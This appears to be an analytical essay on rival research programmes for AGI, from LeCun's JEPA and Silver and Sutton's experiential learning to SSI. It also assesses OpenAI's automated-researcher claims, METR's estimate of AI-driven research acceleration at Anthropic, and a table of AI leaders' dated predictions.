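Some researchers with records as strong as anyone's at OpenAI think its method lacks something essential. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in reasoning training. All four have since started companies to try other approaches. If they are right, Altman did not know how to build AGI in January 2025, but it doesn't follow that any of the four knows how.

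### LeCun's six modules

A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours. The software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles and still sometimes drives in circles, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. LeCun thinks the teenager learns faster because she already has a world model. She can predict what a moving car will do because she has watched things move all her life.

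In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper of 2022, LeCun described a machine that would learn and plan in a similar way. It has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the machine's sensors.
- The world model predicts how that state will change, including what would happen if the machine took a certain action.
- The cost module scores how bad a state is. Builders fix one part of it, which works like pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict future costs.
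- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other five modules to suit the task.

In a familiar situation, the actor responds directly to what the machine perceives. In an unfamiliar one, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results and the cost module scores them. Because the modules are differentiable, the machine can calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost. It uses this to improve its plan a little at a time, as training improves a language model's parameters. The machine then takes the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

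Landi (2022), in *Bold because humble, humble because bold*, remarks that LeCun set out a complete architecture, including each module's role and how information flows between them. But LeCun didn't know how to build every module. He left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated job into smaller goals, which is a large part of what a manager or a scientist does. By the definitions used here, he had a roadmap, and he was unusually frank about its gaps.

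### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's proposal for the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that tries to predict each pixel also wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. A JEPA predicts a summary of what comes next, in four steps:

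1. An encoder turns the part of the video that the machine can see, x, into a list of numbers, s_x.
2. A second encoder turns the part it has to predict, y, into another list, s_y.
3. A predictor guesses s_y from s_x and a further variable, z, which stands for whatever x leaves undecided. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z can stand for left or right.
4. Training changes all three networks to reduce the distance D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)) between the guess and the true summary.

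Suppose s_y is (3, 1) and the predictor guesses (2.8, 1.1). The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05. But if both encoders gave (0, 0) for every video, the distance would always be zero and the machine would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to penalize numbers that don't vary from one video to another, and pairs of numbers that carry the same information. Training must also limit how much information z carries, because otherwise z could contain the answer.

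The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could predict the effects of the arm's movements. Given a photograph of the desired result, the program predicted the results of many sequences of movements and chose the one whose predicted summary was closest to the photograph's. The arm made the first movement in that sequence, and the program planned again. In laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up an object and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box.

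This is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful world model mostly by watching. For the pick-and-place tasks, however, the developers also gave the program photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup, so they were doing the configurator's job themselves. V-JEPA 2 therefore tested the parts of LeCun's plan that he already had some idea how to build, but did not advance the most doubtful part beyond where it stood in 2022.

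LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Tech Times also reports that in late May researchers close to LeCun published a proof about what a JEPA should aim to learn, along with evidence that current models remain brittle. The company hopes to go beyond robots and build world models that simulate abstract causes and effects, such as the likely results of a business decision. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that Michael Rabbat, one of the company's founders, said it was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable.

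LeCun is much more definite about his rivals. At a conference in July he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His record here is mixed. In a January 2022 interview he said that a model trained on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering that question correctly. Describing the result in words is easier than using it to control a robot, but LeCun had predicted that the models would not learn it at all.

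### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) raise a different objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think that a system trained to imitate people can become competent at many things but probably can't surpass people in many important fields, because existing text doesn't contain discoveries that no one has made yet. They also think that developers are running out of text good enough to improve a strong model. They argue that an agent that learned from its own actions would keep producing new data, and that the data would improve as the agent did.

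Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking program to identify the valid ones.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way outside mathematics, and they describe four changes. An agent should have a continuous stream of experience lasting years, so that it can adapt and pursue distant goals. It should act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through conversation. Its rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. Finally, it should plan with a world model, which it corrects whenever a prediction fails, and it might learn to reason in some form other than human language.

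The change to rewards is the most important of these. Today, a developer might pay an expert to read two cake recipes and pick the better one. Training then rewards the model for writing recipes that experts expect to be good. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted. The agent can then discover a good recipe that every expert would have rejected.

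Silver and Sutton argue that a single measure, such as profit or a user's step count, would make a poor goal for a general assistant. They suggest that a neural network should choose and combine measurements to suit each user's request, and that the user's satisfaction should correct the network over time. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that they do not explain how this would work. If a user with an injured knee asks to get fitter, a higher step count may be a bad sign, and the network has to account for that before the knee gets worse. Silver and Sutton partly acknowledged this gap by calling their suggestion a sketch.

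Slow feedback is also a problem. AlphaProof could learn from a hundred million proofs because a computer checks each one quickly. An agent that received one result a day would need about 274,000 years to collect as many. A million copies that shared what they learned could do it in 100 days, so slow feedback does not necessarily rule out the approach. But if each result takes a year, as it might for a business strategy, even a million copies would need a century. The agents would have to learn far more from each result than AlphaProof did, and Silver and Sutton do not show how.

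They acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which mastered Go, chess, poker and StarCraft, did not make the leap from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They nevertheless believed in 2025 that existing technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was a strong enough foundation. Sutton has since sounded less satisfied with it. When he and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab, he said that current deep learning methods needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The goal is clear enough that a failure to meet it would be evident, but it does not explain how to build such an agent.

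Sutton and his colleagues have tested part of their roadmap. In 2024 they showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on thousands of tasks in succession. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the network's least useful units with new ones, which allows the network to continue learning. In an interview described on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which learning something new erases earlier learning. A network that can always learn new things still needs a way to retain old ones, and solving both problems in a model of commercial size would be a major result.

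Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of about $5 billion. In June it chose Google to supply its computing power, and Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* called the use of this kind of learning beyond games an "unproven frontier". By September it had added six people it called co-founders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Its announcements so far have been about money, chips and staff, so the parts of its plan known to work are still those that Silver and his colleagues built at DeepMind, for problems where a computer can score the results.

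### Safe Superintelligence and undisclosed know-how

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They described it as a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it would work towards superintelligence without selling lesser products on the way. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quotes the SSI website, which describes the company as having "one goal and one product". SSI has published almost nothing, unlike LeCun, who published his plan and its gaps.

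The company raised $1 billion within four months and another $2 billion in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia, the chip maker, invested an amount later reported as about $5 billion, which brought the total raised to between $7 billion and $8 billion. The company had no revenue and, in late August, just over 50 employees.

Sutskever gave his fullest account of his thinking in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He divided the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He argued that models were already so large that making them a hundred times larger would no longer transform what they can do, so the field was going "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought the basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He illustrated this with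 two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, he said, but today's models are like the first.

Patel asked what was missing from the way models learn. Sutskever said he had many opinions on this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one that wasn't. He thought a solution must exist because people are an example of it. That is a reason to believe better generalisation is possible, but not a method for achieving it. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. He also described SSI as an attempt to find out whether certain promising ideas were correct, so he was not claiming to know how to build AGI.

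By July 2026 Sutskever was more confident, saying that SSI had research worth scaling up and that Nvidia's computers would let it do so. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him as saying that the work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions. The companies expected SSI's computing power to grow tenfold within a year.

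In August the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI would release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, then announced that he had access to the most important new model of the year, without saying whose it was. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) said he plausibly meant SSI's, since a16z is an investor in the company. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that the model updates its own parameters while it reads a document. If that were true and the method worked reliably, the model could keep learning while in use, which Altman said GPT-5 could not do. SSI does not seem to have publicly launched a model in August or September, and in October Singh was still describing the company by its funding and stated aim.

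Large investments are weaker evidence of a laboratory's prospects than their size suggests. If a successful SSI would be worth $1 trillion and a failed one nothing, an investor who gave it a 3.2% chance of success would value it at $32 billion. SSI's valuation is therefore compatible with a belief that it will probably fail. The new laboratories as a group are little more reassuring. According to figures from The Economist that Singh reports, investors put $23 billion into 29 of them in two years, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

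Nvidia's investment is better evidence, because Nvidia examined SSI's research first. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that the companies' announcement said Nvidia had been given rare access to the secret work. Nvidia's engineers can recognise a weak idea, and presumably they did not find one. But Nvidia would have had reason to invest even if the research were merely interesting, since SSI will need enormous numbers of chips and Globes expects much of the money to come back to Nvidia as orders. Nvidia has also not said what it saw.

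Sutskever has an excellent reputation. He helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, and he backed larger language models before most of his colleagues did. He was right about both ideas when they were unpopular, which is a good reason to fund his next one. But as Teller's case showed, a good record is weak evidence that someone has already solved a new problem.

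Secrecy itself shows almost nothing about SSI's progress, because a laboratory would keep quiet about a great discovery, a modest one or none at all. SSI could easily make a prediction that outsiders could check later, while keeping its trade secrets until it released its model. It could write down its method and the results it expects, then publish a hash of the document, a short code that does not reveal the contents but lets anyone confirm later that they have not changed. It could then release the document with the model. It would also have to say in advance how many such documents it had written, so that it could not prepare fifty different predictions and release only the best.

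### The argument from disagreement

Suppose three developers each say they are 80% sure that theirs is the only route to AGI. At most one can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 240%. On average, the developers are overconfident by at least 47 percentage points. An outsider with no reason to favor any of them should give each at most a one-in-three chance of being right. If confident experts hold incompatible views about how to build something, most of them do not know how to build it.

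The argument is valid, but it requires incompatible claims, and these conflict less than the public quarrels suggest. Before leaving Meta, LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). OpenAI could agree and point out that it also trains its models to reason. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's reasoning training as an early success for their own approach. Marcus lists Sutskever, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who have lost faith in pure scaling, but a person can doubt pure scaling and still believe that language models are most of what AGI needs.

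Hassabis seems to hold roughly that view. In January 2026 he said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning and memory, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. His company builds large language models and is also working on world models. The eventual system may be a language model with LeCun's kind of planning and Sutton's kind of continuous learning, so each side could claim to have been right. That would be good for the field, but it would undermine any developer's claim in 2025 to know how to build AGI, because the system would need parts that others had not yet invented.

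More than one route may also work. Los Alamos built a gun-type bomb and an implosion bomb, and both exploded. An engineer who favoured one design in 1944 would have been wrong only to claim that the other could not work. LeCun comes close to saying that language models cannot lead to AGI, so his position contradicts OpenAI's. His dispute with Silver is mostly about which approach will be quicker.

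Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that the path to AGI could differ depending on whether a system must match people or exceed them, and at which tasks. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an open environment with limited resources will consider continual learning essential, while someone who wants a system that does most office work may consider it a convenience. LeCun and Brockman could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the GPT series leads to AGI.

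OpenAI's supporters reply more simply that the results now favour them. Companies pay to use language models to write software, the models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has lately fallen faster than before. Transformer, which treats the sceptics sympathetically, concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. The rivals can point to work with a robot arm, champion game-playing programs and a theorem prover, though SSI has shown no results. On results alone, OpenAI's approach is the best choice.

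Part of the difference is due to money, since a company that raised its first billion this year has had no chance to match OpenAI's spending. The rivals' limited results are therefore weak evidence about what their methods might eventually do. They are better evidence about whether the rivals know how to build AGI today, and LeCun, Silver and Sutton plainly do not. Impressive results for language models, like the success of the fusion experiment at Greenhouse, count against the sceptics only where they test the ability the sceptics say is missing, such as learning from as few examples as a person needs.

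Dissent also deserves more weight when it comes from someone who has seen a lab's unpublished work. A sound design can persuade well-informed opponents, as the 1951 design for the hydrogen bomb persuaded Oppenheimer's advisers. LeCun has never had access to OpenAI's unpublished work, so his doubts may reflect only what he doesn't know. Sutskever worked there for more than eight years, left four months before the company announced o1, and still thinks that something basic is missing. His dissent is more troubling for OpenAI, although he has a rival company to promote and has not seen what OpenAI has done since he left.

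### The AAAI survey

A survey suggests that many less famous researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published it in March 2025 in a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

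Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked in academia and about half were in North America. They chose to answer, so they may not represent the field, and few of them can have trained one of the largest models. People at the leading companies had seen more of the evidence, but a survey of them alone would probably have leaned towards optimism, as earlier forecasts by people working on AGI did.

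The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, and it did not specify whether these included reasoning training, which had been public for six months when the report came out. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected AGI from language models plus one further idea or thought it was centuries away. The 76% is good evidence that most of these researchers did not think a recipe existed in early 2025, but it is not a reliable guide to how far away they thought one was.

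Since then, language models have improved at tasks that many sceptics thought they couldn't do, including original mathematics. This weakens the case of respondents who answered "very unlikely" because they expected progress to stall within a year or two. It does not refute the majority view, because OpenAI's gains came from new research as well as more computing power. The experiment with OpenAI's older methods would test both Altman's claim and the respondents' opinion.

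### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn from data?

All of these people assume that some learning method will work. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claim to have proved that no method that learns from examples of human behaviour can work in a practical amount of time. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, but claim that finding the right program from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

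They imagine an engineer with very generous advantages. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that chooses a suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples of inputs labelled yes or no. Either some short program labels every input correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
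2. Earlier work showed that this puzzle is extremely hard. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.
3. Suppose that the engineer has a fast learning method that always succeeds. Give it the puzzle's examples as if they were human behaviour.
4. If a short, correct program exists, her method will produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, it can't. Trying the program on some new examples shows which is the case.
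5. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since that is almost certainly impossible, she can't have such a method.

If the proof were sound, nobody, including OpenAI, could know how to build AGI by imitating people. The proof might not apply to Silver and Sutton's approach, because their agents would learn from rewards rather than from a record of what people do.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the weak point in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The third step requires the engineer's method to work on whatever examples the puzzle supplies, but she needs it to work only on examples of human behaviour, which are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible data. Van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think that human behaviour is as hard to learn as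 the hardest possible puzzle. They have shown that no fast method can learn everything, but this does not rule out a fast method for learning what people do.

Applied to photographs labelled cat or dog instead of human behaviour, the same five steps would show that no machine can learn to tell cats from dogs better than chance. Machines have been able to tell them apart for years, because real photographs have regularities that the puzzle's examples need not have.

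Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Nobody has defined human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that it is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for a learning system's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to find first. A transformer is much better at finding some patterns than others, and if human behaviour is made up of the patterns it finds easily, a result about learning in general does not apply to it. His objection doesn't show that human-like intelligence is easy to learn, or that today's networks have the right biases. Whether they do is a question for experiments, and Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people is a claim about the results so far.

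## OpenAI's automated researcher and other dated promises

A developer might build an AI system to find out which of its critics is right about the missing parts of AGI. OpenAI has set dates for such a system. After a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company's goals were "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". On the livestream, Pachocki described the 2028 system as one that could complete larger research projects by itself. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described the promised intern as a system that would run experiments, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries autonomously.

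### Know-how by delegation

These goals imply that a developer need not know how to build AGI if it knows how to build a system that will find out. Similarly, a homeowner who can't repair a boiler may still know how to get it repaired, because she knows a good heating engineer. But the engineer has repaired many boilers. No automated researcher has yet supplied a missing part of AGI, so OpenAI has to base its confidence on something other than a track record.

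The argument has three steps:

1. OpenAI can build a system that does AI research about as well as its own staff.
2. Many copies of that system, working quickly, will find whatever AGI still lacks.
3. OpenAI can recognise the discovery when it comes, and has the chips to use it.

The claim most in need of proof is that copies of an automated researcher will find what is missing for AGI. Los Alamos had many gifted physicists in 1950, but Bethe thought that concentrated work on the Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, would never have led them to the idea that replaced it. More researchers will reliably finish laborious work sooner. They also make an insight more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

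OpenAI can reasonably reply that AI research gives quicker feedback than most sciences. A team can train a small model in hours and measure its loss, so automated researchers could test thousands of unpopular ideas that people never have time for. This kind of search could well find the missing part of AGI if it shows up in small experiments, but would be much slower if it shows up only in a very large model or after months of use.

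The argument may also be circular. A researcher who leads a project for months has to learn from each failed experiment. If an AI system needs continuous learning to do this, OpenAI must solve that problem before it has the system that was supposed to solve it. A weaker system could avoid this circularity by helping people find the answer, but then OpenAI would only be claiming that people will make the discovery sooner with AI tools than without them. That claim is very likely true, but it is much weaker than claiming to know how to build AGI.

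### How OpenAI judged the research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. This definition is weaker than the promise as AI Productivity had summarised it, because it requires neither autonomy nor discoveries. The word "can" also sets no success rate, so a system that completes one three-day task in twenty could arguably qualify.

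Most of the measurements tracked how much OpenAI's staff used AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher's use came to more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users' came to more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts time an agent spends on a bad idea the same as time spent on a good one.

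Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company noted that it also had much more computing power. The number of questions in an internal help channel had fallen, and one team had stopped holding office hours. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote.

The most relevant measurement was how often agents succeeded, as judged by an AI classifier. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction. Those were the longest tasks for which OpenAI discussed a figure, so the results are weak evidence about tasks lasting a few days.

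OpenAI may well have met its goal as it defined it, but outsiders can't tell because, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes, the company itself set and defined the goal, took the measurements and published the assessment.

### What the agents could do alone in October

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November in a second report, also called *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the estimated share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The share depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds two figures from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

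| Kind of work | Share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could raise the success rate, if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and give them more of those tasks, or lower it, if researchers come to trust agents and give them harder work.

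A rough calculation shows how far agents with these success rates are from doing research unaided. Suppose a three-day project consists of four six-hour tasks, and an agent has a 35% chance of completing each. It completes the whole project 0.35⁴ of the time, or 1.5%. If four agents instead try the same six-hour task separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are beyond every agent, so 82% is too high. But the benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on whether someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

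OpenAI's staff value the agents. In a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, and they measure how useful the agents are, not whether they can do research by themselves. Physicists in 1990 might have given up many colleagues to keep their computers, although the computers could not do physics on their own.

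### Who had the ideas

The best evidence on whether agents can find missing parts comes from interviews for the November report, in which OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea and said models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

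The sample is small and relies on people's memories, and a researcher may forget which side of a conversation an idea came from. Even so, the change is real and happened within a few months, in the part of the process where OpenAI's case is weakest. The researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste", the judgement to pick a promising question, but one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

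Taste is hard to measure. Zvi reports that models' scores on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests judgement about AI safety research, have been falling over time when testers remove a shortcut, and some are now worse than chance. One explanation he offers is that the answers are matters of opinion and the models have come to disagree with whoever wrote them.

A more direct test of whether agents can find missing ideas would use discoveries that people have already made. OpenAI could train a model only on text written before September 2024, when the company announced o1, give the model chips for experiments and see whether it invents the kind of reasoning training used for o1. It would be difficult to remove every later document that hints at the answer, and critics could say that researchers were already discussing the idea. But success on several such tests would be much better evidence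 that research can be delegated to agents than any amount of agent use.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reports a similar change to OpenAI's, with its model Claude having "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Like OpenAI's success rates, the figure describes how people and AI divide the work, and is little evidence of how fast the research as a whole is moving.

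For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Using the company's index of test scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

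The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other methods give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two findings may be compatible, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

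Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly.

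Even if the employees were right about themselves, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. Suppose that agents make half of a laboratory's work 12 times faster and leave the other half unchanged. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of its former time, so the laboratory is 1.85 times as fast. Even if the agents did their half instantly, the laboratory would be only twice as fast. OpenAI likewise says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

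METR's check was more independent than OpenAI's assessment of its own intern. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It also disagreed with Anthropic, which had told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of the same document to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

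Outsiders still have to trust METR, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details would help others go faster. He also wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

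Some readers expect the acceleration to cause further acceleration. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

Whether faster research leads to still faster research depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first improvement took 12 months. If every improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and then 6.75. If every improvement needs three times as much work, they take 18 months and then 27. Neither calculation predicts what the improvements will be. A laboratory could double its pace on tasks that computers can mark and get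 no closer to continuous learning, just as a faster calculation of the original Super would only have shown sooner that the design failed.

### Benchmark trends and real tasks

Forecasters often use METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated researcher will arrive. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) calculates these horizons from 228 tasks, and the horizons have grown exponentially for years. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours.

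The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares this trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their staff's use of AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he had raised the figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

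Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the particular problem, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for that, the real tasks AI can complete would be three or four times shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Naam attributes the rest of the gap to test designers choosing tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. The puzzles GPS solved were also tasks a computer could mark.

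Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the agents look weak. At OpenAI they also completed nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, and a researcher who can check the result in five minutes will gladly accept those odds. An automated researcher that works alone for months needs a success rate closer to 80%, because nobody will be there to discard the failures. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time would have to grow 150-fold, from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a 40-hour week by March 2028, doubling about every ten weeks. That could happen, especially if OpenAI finds a new method, but the data from its own staff don't yet show a trend that would reach 40 hours by then.

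### Eight predictions by four leaders

The heads of AI companies have made many other dated forecasts. Those in the table come from Altman's essays *Moore's Law for Everything* and *The Gentle Singularity*, Amodei's interview with Dwarkesh Patel and his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, public remarks by Musk and Hassabis, and Altman's statements about OpenAI's goals. Words in quotation marks are exact.

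| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | In "the next five years" programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2026 | Came true early | No formal judge, but any user of a chatbot can see it |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that for an hour or so seems "basically like a generally well educated human" could arrive in "two or three years" | August 2026 | Roughly true of conversation | No agreed judge |
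| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | December 2025 | Missed | Musk, who in January 2026 gave a later date |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year" | December 2025 | Missed | His company Isomorphic Labs, which moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed across the industry | Amodei, who said in October 2025 that it was true within Anthropic |
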